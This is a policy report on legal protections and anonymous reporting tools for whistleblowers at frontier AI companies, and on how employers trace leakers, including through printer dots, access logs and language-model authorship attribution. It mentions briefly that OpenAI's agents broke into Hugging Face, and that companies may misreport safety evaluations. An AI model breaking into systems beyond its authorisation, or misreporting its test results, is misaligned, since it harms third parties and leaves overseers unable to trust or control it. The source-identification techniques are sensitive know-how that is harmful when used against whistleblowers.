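Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the accounting fraud at Enron. It protects people who tell a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor about fraud against shareholders or breaches of securities rules. It covers employees of publicly traded companies and their subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court has extended it to employees of their contractors. Google DeepMind's American staff should qualify because the parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded. An employee who wins can get her job back and compensation meant to cover her losses.

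According to Gitau and colleagues, the Department of Labor read the act so narrowly that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress corrected this in 2010, eight years after passing the act. SB 53's definition of "covered employee" could cause similar trouble.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provides reinstatement and double back pay for whistleblowers who suffer retaliation, as well as financial rewards for whistleblowing. The SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers by mid-2025, according to Bullock and Arnold. But since the Supreme Court's decision in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Act's ban on retaliation has protected only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only her manager has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, if it applies to her company.

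Judith could use these laws only if her test result was also a securities matter. If the company had told investors that the model had passed all its cyber tests, she could report that it had misled them. This is plausible in an industry that depends so heavily on investors' money, but the law would then protect her for warning about investors' losses rather than about the water supply.

A separate statute, 41 U.S.C. 4712, protects employees of federal contractors. ModernAction's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025*, an unofficial summary of a bill to strengthen these rules, describes the existing protection as covering substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety as well as misuse of federal money. Frontier AI companies sell to the government, so the statute could help some insiders, but it is less clear how closely the danger must be connected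 to the government contract. The Senate passed the bill on 29 April 2026, according to Bill Sponsor's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025*, a page on a legislative tracking site. Newsroom America (2026) reported that the bill was on the House floor schedule on 30 November.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety duties for large frontier developers, takes effect in January 2027. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the state will rely on its existing whistleblower law to protect AI staff. That law protects employees and contractors who reasonably believe that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no threshold of 50 casualties. If Judith worked in Manhattan, she would probably be protected if she took her test report to a public body, although she would ordinarily have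 to try to tell the company first.

Illinois has its own frontier AI law, SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027. Employees there do not need it for protection, because the state's general whistleblower statute already covers every employee. According to LawAI, that statute protects disclosures made in the good-faith belief that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The new acts in New York and Illinois should still help whistleblowers indirectly, by creating more duties whose breach an employee can report. The state where most frontier staff work offers less protection than either for a warning like Judith's.

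### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would change

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792) in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors throughout the AI industry. It sets no computing threshold and would not require them to work on safety. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal a state-of-the-art system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, any member of Congress, and people inside the company with authority to act.

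An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. She could win her job back, double back pay with interest, and damages. No contract could take these rights away, and the company could not force her into arbitration first.

Judith could then report the model to a member of Congress without having to identify a broken law or count casualties. The company would probably reply that it had responded appropriately by adding safeguards. This is why Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response. They argue the words would make the whistleblower prove both that the danger exists and that the response was inadequate, and would give the employer a ready-made defence. The federal law for government employees protects reports of a substantial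 and specific danger without that condition.

They also note that the bill leaves out violations of state law, so it would not protect a report that a company had breached SB 53. It does not clearly cover researchers at outside evaluation organisations, who do not work for the company but may discover that it has misreported their results. It offers no emergency court order while a case is pending. It also does nothing specific for the many employees on work visas, who may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs, and double back pay might not make up for that.

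### The bills at the end of 2026

S.1792 was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 organisations that wrote in support to the chairman of the committee holding the bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) thought S.1792 had a better chance as part of the annual defence bill. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed a nearly identical amendment to the defence bill in June, and Congress usually finishes that bill in December.

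The main rival is a broader package from Representative Jay Obernolte, who also co-sponsored the House version of S.1792. His June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. In July he introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

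Federal legislation could also leave whistleblowers worse off. The FRONTIER Act would set national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress replaced California's rules with national ones but left out whistleblower protections, safety staff in California could lose the right to warn about catastrophic risks that break no law.

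### Journalists and private safety groups

All of these laws protect disclosures made to the government, within the company, or both. None of them lists journalists or private safety organisations as recipients, and S.1792 would not add either. Courts have taken such lists literally. After Boeing fired two auditors for talking to a Seattle newspaper, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect them because it does not mention the press.

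Some other laws do protect talking to the press. Federal labour law protects many workers who act together to tell the press about their pay or working conditions, but a model's danger to the public usually doesn't count as either. Government employees can also be protected when they disclose directly to the public. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from long flights. Gitau and colleagues call it unprecedented in the United States to let employees make such disclosures, which is true of the statutes that might help AI staff but not of the law for government employees.

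The gap affects ordinary professional contact as well as leaks. An employee who asks an outside researcher whether a test result is as bad as it looks has made a disclosure to someone who isn't on the law's lists of protected recipients. This is part of why the October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI are so worrying for safety staff, whoever is right about the facts. AIWI's Third Opinion service tries to work around the problem by letting insiders ask independent experts anonymous questions without revealing confidential information.

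Gitau and colleagues argue that current law makes an employee choose between staying within the official channels, even when they have clearly failed, and going public and losing all protection. They propose protecting public disclosure on conditions much like those in Article 15 of the EU Directive, except that an internal report alone could satisfy the requirement to report first. The protection would not cover classified information. They also suggest that public warnings could replace some regulation, because companies could innovate freely as long as staff could raise the alarm.

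A further argument is that the officials who receive reports may have little power to act on them. LawAI points out that California's emergency services office, which receives incident reports, has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour. The state's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may therefore be protected only when telling people who can't do anything about it. A newspaper can't order a company to stop a release either, but its coverage can embarrass the company.

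On the other side, LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would put trade secrets and public safety at risk. Officials can handle sensitive documents securely, whereas a journalist may be unable to judge which parts are dangerous. Bullock and Arnold therefore think it sensible that S.1792 covers only disclosures to government and internal recipients. Another argument for leaving the press out is political, since the bill has met little organised opposition so far and a right to go to the newspapers would probably provoke some.

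The security objection is strong against publishing Judith's prompts, but much weaker against her telling a reporter that the company is about to release a model that failed a cyber test. Congress could protect what she tells the reporter, but not publication of the prompts, by limiting the right to what the public needs to understand the danger. Deciding when the official route has failed is harder. If an agency is silent for four weeks, it might be ignoring her or investigating quietly, and she would have to guess which.

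### When a confidentiality agreement does not bind

US courts usually enforce the contracts adults sign, including confidentiality agreements and non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company even when it is based on public facts. Courts sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce these agreements against a genuine whistleblower, but few employees will want to rely on that. OpenAI's former exit agreements contained both kinds of promise, and departing employees who refused to sign put their shares at risk.

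SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from telling the SEC about a possible securities law violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to show that the agreement silenced any particular employee. This matters because people who believe a contract binds them may never ask a lawyer whether it does. Gitau and colleagues want a similar rule in S.1792. The bill would stop companies from enforcing such agreements against protected disclosures, but it would not punish them for using intimidating language.

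SB 53 already goes further than S.1792 in this respect, because it forbids a frontier developer even to enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a disclosure the act protects or from reporting lawbreaking under section 1102.5. For other employees, section 1102.5 forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents such reports. A standard agreement that every new employee must sign would arguably count as a policy, but the section does not mention contracts.

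Even if the agreement is cancelled, a company can still sue over trade secrets, because that claim does not require a contract. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity from civil and criminal liability to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". That wording does not cover someone who reports a danger that is legal. A covered employee who confidentially reports a lawful catastrophic risk to the California Attorney General therefore has state protection against retaliation but may lack the federal immunity. A lawsuit against her would probably count as retaliation in California, but it is uncertain whether state law could defeat a claim under the federal act.

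Neither Rule 21F-17 nor SB 53 nor the trade-secret immunity allows an employee to give a confidential document to a reporter. The table shows the law as of early December 2026 for an employee in California, except where it names another state.

| Concern | Recipient | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of any law, including SB 53 | Government agency, manager or colleague who can investigate | Section 1102.5, for all employees but not contractors |
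| Large developer breaks its own published safety framework | The same | Section 1102.5, because SB 53 makes this a violation of law |
| Lawful danger that meets SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk | California Attorney General, federal authority, manager or covered colleague who can investigate | SB 53, for covered employees only |
| Other lawful danger, such as Judith's | Government agency or manager | No clear protection in California; general whistleblower laws in New York and Illinois; S.1792 would add federal protection |
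| Fraud against investors | SEC | Dodd-Frank; also Sarbanes-Oxley at publicly traded companies |
| Fraud against investors | Manager | Sarbanes-Oxley at publicly traded companies; section 1102.5 |
| Danger to the public connected with a federal contract | Federal authorities or management | 41 U.S.C. 4712, though the necessary connection is unclear |
| Suspected lawbreaking that involves trade secrets | Government official or lawyer, in confidence | Immunity from liability for revealing the secret, under the Defend Trade Secrets Act |
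| Any of these | Journalist, private safety group or the public | None under these statutes |

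## How do anonymous submission tools work, and what do they hide?

If Judith takes her test report to a reporter, none of the American statutes in the table above protects her, so keeping her job would depend on the company not finding out. Ordinary email and phone calls leave records with other companies, and US investigators have used such records to find alleged sources without any journalist naming them. SecureDrop's documentation cites the government's secret subpoena for the records of 20 Associated Press phone lines and its warrant for a Fox News reporter's Gmail account. An AI company cannot get a search warrant, but if it sued over trade secrets, it could ask the court for records of who had contacted whom.

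An engineer like Judith, who doesn't know any reporters, has to approach a stranger without leaving a trace. Myers (2025), who works on SecureDrop, calls this the first-contact problem in *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop*. Most anonymous messaging systems are little use for this because the two sides have to exchange encryption keys beforehand. Myers points out that only the source needs to be anonymous. The newsroom can therefore publish a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to it, and keep the private key that decrypts those messages.

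### SecureDrop

SecureDrop is free software that a newsroom runs on its own servers. The programmer Aaron Swartz started the project, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US nonprofit, has maintained it since 2013.

A source first opens Tor Browser, which routes her traffic through several volunteers' computers, none of which can identify both where it comes from and where it is going. The newsroom's SecureDrop is an onion service, a site that can be reached only through Tor. The newsroom never receives her network address, the number that identifies her internet connection, and her internet provider cannot tell which site she is visiting.

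The site gives her a codename of seven random words from a list of about 7,000. That allows roughly 8 × 10^26 combinations, far too many to guess. The codename is both her username and her password, and she has to remember it or write it down, because Tor Browser erases its record of the visit when she closes the browser. The journalists see a different random name for her.

When a source sends a message or a file, the server encrypts it with the newsroom's public key. It does not record her network address or anything about her computer. It keeps the date and time of only her latest message, so someone who later searched the server could not reconstruct the history of her contact with the journalist.

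In SecureDrop's original design, a journalist downloads the encrypted file, carries it on a USB stick to a laptop that never goes online, and decrypts it there, so any malware in the file cannot send anything out. In SecureDrop's current documentation, the SecureDrop Workstation replaces this arrangement with a single laptop that opens files in an isolated environment with no internet access. The Workstation left its pilot stage in 2024, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *SecureDrop looking back at 2025*.

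The newsroom holds the private key, so it can read everything the source sends, but it learns nothing else about her. Anyone with a court order for the server's contents has to serve it on the newsroom, whose lawyers can contest it. But those lawyers represent the newspaper, and the source gets no legal advice of her own.

SecureDrop's main weakness is that it is not end-to-end encrypted, meaning that the sender's and recipient's devices are not the only ones that can read a message. The newsroom's server handles the text in readable form before encrypting it. According to SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, written for an early version, an attacker who took over the server could read submissions as they arrived and see codenames as sources logged in. In 2017, the Freedom of the Press Foundation found a flaw in how some newsrooms had installed the software that might have allowed such an attack.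 It thought an attack very unlikely, but advised newsrooms that had a government as an adversary to reinstall. According to The Intercept's *Why we reinstalled SecureDrop* (2017), an attacker could have read documents but could not have learned the sources' network addresses.

Auditors have found few serious problems since. The security firm 7ASecurity (2024) identified three vulnerabilities and confirmed that the developers had fixed them. In 2026 another firm, X41 D-Sec, tested a new application for journalists before its release and found one medium-severity and three low-severity issues, none easy to exploit. But the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Security audit of new SecureDrop Inbox completed* acknowledges that some of the auditors' other criticisms concern the basic architecture. The server still encrypts submissions, and nothing limits the damage if somebody steals the key that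 decrypts them.

*The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) describes the planned solution, a new protocol, and analyses it mathematically. The new protocol encrypts messages end to end in the source's browser, so a newsroom could safely rent a cloud server. SecureDrop currently needs hardware costing more than $2,000 and someone with the skill to maintain it, which puts it out of reach of many small organisations. The developers planned to begin integrating the protocol in 2026, so for now a source should assume she is using the old design.

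### Signal and GlobaLeaks

SecureDrop is slow for reporters as well as sources. At The Guardian, a small technical team reads the submissions and relays messages between sources and reporters. Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues (2025) interviewed five Guardian journalists for *CoverDrop White Paper* and found that they clearly preferred Signal for talking to sources online. The journalists often asked people who had first written through SecureDrop to switch to Signal.

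Signal is a free messaging app with end-to-end encryption. The keys are on the two users' devices, so neither Signal nor a phone company can read the messages. Myers considers its protocol the state of the art for general messaging, but it could not simply replace SecureDrop's encryption because it requires each device to store a changing set of keys, and SecureDrop is supposed to leave no such data on a source's computer.

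Signal hides the content of messages better than it hides the fact that someone is sending them. An observer may be able to tell that somebody is in contact with a journalist, according to *Guardian source messaging tech bringing in 'much higher quality' of tips* (Tobitt, 2026). The recipient may also learn who the source is. In 2024 The Intercept warned sources that it would see their phone numbers if they wrote to it on Signal. Signal now lets people use usernames instead, and The Intercept publishes its reporters' usernames. Even so, a source who writes from her everyday account will often be confidential rather than anonymous.

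GlobaLeaks, like SecureDrop, is free software for receiving anonymous reports and relies on Tor. An early comparison, the Tow Center's *A Word on GlobaLeaks*, judged it much easier to install than SecureDrop, but noted that news organisations in the United States, Canada and Britain were not using it. Nonprofits do use it, including AIWI. How much a source can trust a GlobaLeaks site depends largely on the organisation running it, because that organisation controls the server and receives the reports.

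### Hiding among a newspaper's readers

Tor hides which site a person visits, but not that she is using Tor. Few people use Tor, so using it on an office network might attract attention. The Guardian's Secure Messaging, which opened to readers in June 2025, avoids this problem by putting the submission tool inside the paper's ordinary news app. It uses a design called CoverDrop, which The Guardian developed with the University of Cambridge.

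Every copy of the app regularly sends the newspaper small encrypted messages, whether or not its owner has ever contacted a journalist. Almost all of them are cover traffic, fake messages that hide the real ones. When a source writes something, the app sends her message in place of the next fake one. All messages are the same length and are sent at a random time after the user closes the app, typically about ten minutes later. Someone watching her connection sees the same pattern as for any other reader, and the app had about a million daily users in September 2025.

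The app encrypts the source's text twice, first with the journalist's public key and then with that of the CoverNode, a server on The Guardian's premises. The CoverNode removes the outer layer of encryption and discards fake messages. It then shuffles the real ones and publishes them in batches of fixed size, adding new fakes to fill each batch. Each journalist's software downloads every batch and tries to decrypt every message, but succeeds only with those meant for that journalist.

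Each party sees only part of the information. The cloud companies that carry the traffic can see readers' network addresses but cannot tell which messages are real. The CoverNode can tell which messages are real and which journalist they are for, but cannot read them. The journalist can read the text but does not learn who sent it.

Hugenroth and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who obtained the CoverNode's keys could identify sources. The Open Technology Fund's *About CoverDrop* states that the CoverNode runs inside a protected area of the processor, which would make its keys harder to steal. The June 2025 white paper, however, describes this protection as still only planned.

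The app is also designed to protect a source whose phone is seized. Every copy creates an encrypted file of the same size, so having the file does not show that the phone's owner has written to anyone. On an iPhone, a passphrase of three random words unlocks the file. A security chip limits guessing to about one attempt per second, so trying every combination would take about 14,000 years. The file gives much less protection if the phone has spyware that records the screen, or if somebody can secretly copy its contents twice and compare the copies.

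All this makes the tool less convenient for the source. Messages can take up to an hour to arrive and hold only about 800 characters each, and she cannot attach files. Judith could describe her test result, but the journalist would have to direct her to SecureDrop or the post if she wanted to send the report itself.

Luke Hoyland, who leads The Guardian's investigations and reporting developer teams, told Tobitt that the tips were "orders of magnitude better" than those from any other platform. He thought the paper was hearing from people who had been intimidated by the most secure alternatives. If he is right, clumsy software had been keeping some sources away, and neither stronger encryption nor a better statute would have changed that. But he was describing his own product and gave no figures, and The Guardian would not name any resulting stories because it feared exposing sources. The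 paper also coaches people on how to write a useful tip, which could explain much of the improvement.

7ASecurity tested CoverDrop in early 2024 and found seven medium-severity flaws, and the developers fixed them all. The test covered model versions of the app that other newspapers could adopt, not The Guardian's own apps. The journalists' software was unfinished at the time. By March 2026 no other newsroom was believed to have adopted the system, although the code is free.

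The cover traffic would help Judith against an adversary who can watch her internet connection, such as an intelligence agency. Her employer can normally do that only on its own network and devices. If she writes from home on her own phone, SecureDrop and Secure Messaging probably hide her contact from the company about equally well. SecureDrop's threat model assumes that a large corporation will mostly use known software flaws. That may underestimate what a frontier AI company can do, given that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but deliberately hacking a newspaper would be a serious crime.

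### Psst's digital safe

Psst, a nonprofit that gives free legal help to technology and government workers, began accepting submissions in January 2025. Insiders can use its digital safe to ask for a lawyer immediately, or to deposit information and wait until someone else at the same company reports something similar.

The second option is meant for people who don't want to be the first to come forward or who know only part of the story. A research group at Harvard helped build it, and the Applied Social Media Lab's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes four steps. Someone submits a disclosure, and the system checks that they are an insider. It then stores the disclosure in encrypted escrow, where nobody can read it. When enough disclosures on the same subject have arrived from insiders at the same company, the system unlocks them for review.

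It is hard to verify that somebody works at a company without learning her name. If she proved it by signing in through an ordinary account, she would reveal personal information to the account provider, Psst or both. The Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* sets the goal of collecting only the information an outsider needs to confirm her job.

Psst's staff appear to have more control over the safe than the four steps suggest. Psst asks depositors a few questions so that its legal team knows whether to decrypt the deposit and contact them. Jones (2025) reported in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* that Psst's employees were still doing the matching themselves in August 2025, though they planned to automate it. It therefore seems that depositors have to trust the lawyers not to read their information early, because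 the lawyers can decrypt it.

Psst's lawyers are, or may become, the insider's own lawyers. According to AIWI's *Psst.org*, a guide to the service, initial consultations can be anonymous and are privileged, so courts generally cannot force either side to reveal them. Psst has lawyers licensed in California, New York and Washington DC. The federal trade-secret immunity may also cover what the insider tells them. Psst does not want documents in the first message, but it asks for contact details, such as a Signal number. An insider who wants to remain anonymous needs contact details that do not lead back to her.

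Waiting for a match would make little sense for Judith, whose concern is about a release four weeks away. Only eleven colleagues have read her report, and one of them would have to be worried enough to contact the same nonprofit within the month. The safe suits slower problems, such as a safety team that has been losing its influence for a year. In one of Psst's first cases, several former Microsoft employees disclosed that the company was marketing AI to oil companies while promoting its climate benefits. Psst's legal director told Time that Microsoft could not immediately identify the source of the information, and so could not go after one person.

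### AIWI's anonymous channels

AIWI's Third Opinion service is for an earlier stage, when an insider wants to know whether her concern is justified. She submits a question through a GlobaLeaks site that AIWI runs on its own server in Germany. The site can be reached only over Tor, and it gives her a login code instead of asking for an email address, so she has to keep checking for a reply. AIWI then normally arranges a call to refine the question and choose experts. She joins through anonymous calling software, with her camera off and without giving her real name. The experts see the question only after agreeing to keep it confidential.

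AIWI asks Judith what type of organisation she works for so that it can find independent experts, but she need not name the company. AIWI's staff can read her question and hear her voice, while the experts see only the agreed wording. AIWI's *Third Opinion* does not allow confidential information, so Judith could ask how worrying it would be if a model gave untrained users effective help attacking industrial control systems, without mentioning a test or a release. The answer might take several weeks, and the experts could judge only the general question, not her evidence.

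AIWI says GlobaLeaks is regularly audited. AIWI encrypts both its disks and the stored data, and it deletes conversations after 21 days without activity, so it might have nothing left to hand over if a court ordered it to produce an old question.

Insiders can also contact AIWI anonymously for help in choosing a support organisation. AIWI's *Contact Hub* warns them not to describe their concern in these conversations, which are not legally privileged and might be disclosed in later proceedings. Judith would need a lawyer, at Psst or another group AIWI lists, before discussing the report itself.

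Leaving aside the EU AI Office's inbox, described earlier, these are the differences that matter most:

| Tool | Message content | Fact of contact | Network address | Identity from the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDrop | Encrypted in transit and in storage, but readable on the newsroom's server on arrival | Tor hides the site visited, but not the use of Tor | Hidden | Hidden unless the source reveals it |
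| GlobaLeaks, as AIWI runs it | Encrypted in storage; AIWI can read it | As for SecureDrop | Hidden | Hidden, though AIWI may hear the source's voice |
| Signal | Only the source and the recipient can read it | An observer may be able to detect it | Signal's servers receive it | A username can hide the phone number |
| The Guardian's Secure Messaging | Only the source and the chosen journalist can read it | Hidden among other readers' traffic | Visible to cloud companies, but looks like any reader's | Hidden unless the source reveals it |
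| Psst's safe | Psst's legal team can decrypt it | Tor can hide the site visited | Hidden if the source uses Tor | The source can stay anonymous, but the lawyers can decrypt her contact details |

### What remains visible

All these tools depend on the source's own device being safe. Psst warns visitors that if they are using a work computer or network, their employer may already have logged the visit. Reading a newspaper's instructions can also leave a trace, so the Freedom of the Press Foundation advises newsrooms to put their tip page on their main website rather than a separate one. An observer can usually see which site somebody visits but not which page.

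No submission tool can change who had access to the information. Whatever software Judith uses, the company knows the names of the twelve people in the candidate pool. A journalist can remove the document's metadata, which is hidden information such as the author's name or the time of the last edit, but the prompts and results would still point to a particular test. AIWI recognises this problem and advises insiders, when wording a question, to imagine a knowledgeable colleague reading it and consider whether that person could identify the source.

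The source may also have to give up some of her anonymity to get her story published. Reporters at The Guardian told Hugenroth and colleagues that a source seldom remains completely anonymous to the journalist throughout an investigation, because the newspaper has to check her claims and may need to confirm where she works. By the time the story appears, Judith may well be a confidential source rather than an anonymous one. The reporter will probably also ask the company for comment before publishing, and the questions alone could reveal which test report was leaked.

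## How are anonymous sources identified?

To identify an anonymous source, an employer usually starts with its own files and the people who opened them. It does not have to break SecureDrop to do this, and the search works just as well if the source told the reporter everything in person.

### What the information gives away

Investigators normally draw their first list of suspects from the company's access logs, which can show who opened, copied or printed a file. A calendar shows who attended the meeting where someone presented it. But these records miss people who heard about the contents over lunch or saw them on a colleague's screen. The list therefore often leaves out possible sources, and an investigator who forgets this may blame someone innocent.

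The content of the disclosure narrows the list of possible sources. Gold, in *Anonymity*, a guide for journalists who work with whistleblowers, points out that an employer can often trace a specific disclosure to the job and expertise of the person who made it. A story that mentions only a worrying cyber result could come from anyone who had heard about Judith's report, but one that explains why the first three prompts failed and the fourth worked points to whoever ran the test. The details that convince a reporter that a source is genuine often also identify the source.

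Marks in a document can also help identify who leaked it. Many colour printers add barely visible dots that encode the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing (Los Angeles Times, 2017). A company can also give different groups slightly different versions of a text, so that a leaked copy shows which group it came from. Such marks help the company only if it sees the document or an exact copy, so the source is safer if the reporter describes the document instead of reproducing it.

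Marcum and Young (2019), in *Blowing the Whistle in the Digital Age*, imagine an employee who prints a complaint at work and mails it anonymously to her company. The company identifies her from the marks the printer left on the page and from its system logs. It later dismisses her without mentioning the complaint, so she has no clear evidence that the complaint was the reason.

Timing can also help identify a source. If the newspaper first called on a Friday, the company can look for people who opened the file in the days before, especially anyone with no obvious reason to need a six-month-old report that week. Judith is slightly better off because all twelve readers opened her report at about the same time.

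An insider's earlier complaint may identify her more reliably than any log. Gold, citing a 2011 survey, writes that more than 95% of whistleblowers first try to solve the problem internally. AIWI's lower figure of three-quarters covers only people who won SEC awards. On either figure, most sources have already told the company what worries them by the time a reporter calls. If Judith objected to the release in a meeting and her colleagues kept quiet, the company may not look at the other eleven. Laws that send people to their employer first, as New York's ordinarily does, give the company a fair chance to fix the problem, but if it doesn't, the employee has already given up much of her anonymity.

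Complaining through an internal hotline avoids this only if the hotline is really anonymous. Marcum and Young argue that most commercial systems sold to American companies do not protect anonymity adequately. They blame lawmakers, who required publicly traded companies to set up anonymous channels without defining anonymity.

### From 400 people to four

Suppose that 400 people can open a document, and a newspaper publishes a page of it. The page carries a mark from a version that went to only a tenth of them, which leaves 40. A tenth of those 40 opened the file in the fortnight before the newspaper first called, which leaves four:

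400 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 4

An investigator with the logs can count how many of the 40 fit the timing. An insider who wants to estimate her risk beforehand usually knows only the separate rates. If she multiplies them, she assumes that the clues are independent, meaning that people who received the marked version were as likely as anyone else to open the file in that fortnight. This may well be false. If the marked version went to a team preparing for a meeting that fortnight, 30 of the 40 might have opened it, leaving 30 suspects. If the version was an old draft that nobody else had looked at for months, the source might be the only suspect.

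The calculation also assumes that the source fits both clues. If she photographed the page on a colleague's screen, the version mark points to the colleague, and none of the four remaining suspects is the source.

Judith is in a much smaller pool, with only eleven colleagues. A single clue that fits one person in ten would also fit about one of them by chance, leaving the company with roughly two suspects.

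Leaking more than once is also dangerous, because the company can compare the lists of people who could have known each piece of information. Suppose one of the four suspects in the larger example leaks again, and a tenth of the staff could have known the new information. If the lists are independent, there is a 73% chance that none of the three innocent suspects is on the second list, which would leave only the source.

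Sources are harder to identify when a story draws on several of them. Mills's article on unreleased models drew on more than two dozen people, and possibly none of them knew everything in it. An investigator who looked for one person with access to all of it might find nobody.

A company may not need to identify which suspect was the source. An American employer can usually dismiss all four suspects, or move them to work where they see nothing sensitive, without proving which of them talked. An employer in Dublin would have to justify each dismissal, but it could still quietly stop sending them test reports.

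### The Reality Winner case

Court documents about a 2017 intelligence leak show that a few clues can quickly identify a source. Reality Winner, a 25-year-old Air Force veteran, worked for a contractor at a National Security Agency (NSA) site in Augusta, Georgia. On 9 May 2017 she searched the agency's classified system, found a four-day-old report on Russian attempts to hack American voting systems, and printed it. She took it out of the building and mailed it to The Intercept without giving her name. The Intercept (2017) said its staff did not know who the source was.

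On 24 May the reporter sent photographs of the document to a government contractor he knew, to check that it was genuine, and mentioned that the envelope had an Augusta postmark. The contractor thought the document was a fake. On 30 May The Intercept contacted the NSA about its planned story and gave the agency a copy of the document. On 1 June the NSA notified the FBI, and the contractor told the NSA about his conversation with the reporter.

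*Application for a Search Warrant* (Garrick, 2017), by the FBI agent on the case, describes what the agency found. The pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. An internal audit showed that six people had printed the report. The agency examined their desk computers, and only Winner's showed email contact with The Intercept. She had written from her personal Gmail account in March, apparently to ask for podcast transcripts, more than a month before the report existed. The agency also found that she had printed no other intelligence report in May, and that this one was unrelated to her job.

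FBI agents went to her home on 3 June. She admitted printing, removing and mailing the report (Garrick 2017, *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant*). They arrested her that day, two days after the agency had notified the FBI and two days before The Intercept published its story. She pleaded guilty and received a prison sentence of five years and three months (U.S. Department of Justice, *Federal Government Contractor Sentenced for Removing and Transmitting Classified Materials*). The Freedom of the Press Foundation called it the longest sentence a federal court had ever given a source of the press.

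The case became famous for the printer dots on the scanned document that The Intercept published. The security expert Robert Graham decoded the dots, which pointed to a particular printer and a time on 9 May (Fortune, 2017). But Winner was already under arrest when the scans appeared, and Garrick did not mention the dots in either affidavit. The government may still have used them. The reporter had sent out a copy with the markings on it, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, and Garrick noted that he had not included everything he knew. But the dots would have added little, because the print log had already produced six names.

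Winner later blamed The Intercept, calling its staff "extremely sloppy" in an interview quoted in The Daily Beast's *Reality Winner Vents at The Intercept*. The Intercept's editor-in-chief had already admitted that its practices "fell short" and taken responsibility. The reporter should not have told anyone about the postmark. But responsible newspapers routinely ask for comment before publishing such a document, and the agency could check its print log as soon as it knew which report had leaked. The Intercept (2018) also pointed out that the government had used several methods to find her.

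A better submission tool probably would not have kept Winner from being identified either. SecureDrop would have eliminated the postmark, but not the print log or her email about the podcast. That email was weak evidence by itself, but such evidence can be enough when there are few suspects. If one employee in fifty had ever emailed The Intercept from work, there would be only about a 10% chance that at least one of the five innocent suspects had done so.

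The NSA narrowed its list from six names to one by auditing its own logs and computers, before the FBI spoke to Winner. An AI company can do the same, although the NSA keeps stricter records than most employers and no AI company can send agents to search an employee's home.

### Writing style

Language models can now identify some authors from their writing alone. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested whether models could name the author of a single text without internet access, a list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. The largest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The reviews and the reviewers' names had never been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49% and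 GPT-6.1 Sol for 22%.

The results depend heavily on how much of a person's writing the model has already seen. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it rated as most familiar, and for none by people it rated as unknown. On Reddit, it identified 69% of comments by users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of those by inactive users. Many safety researchers publish papers and blog posts under their own names, and the ICML reviewers come from much the same profession. This method is unlikely to identify someone in operations who has never published anything.

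The models' stated confidence is also a fairly good guide to whether they are right. On the recent public texts that Desai and colleagues collected, Fable 5.2 reported at least 25% confidence in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. Only 0.3% of its answers were both wrong and given with at least 80% confidence. An employer could therefore ignore the low-confidence answers. But if it acted on every answer with at least 25% confidence, about one accusation in eight would name the wrong person, which is a lot if each one ends in a dismissal.

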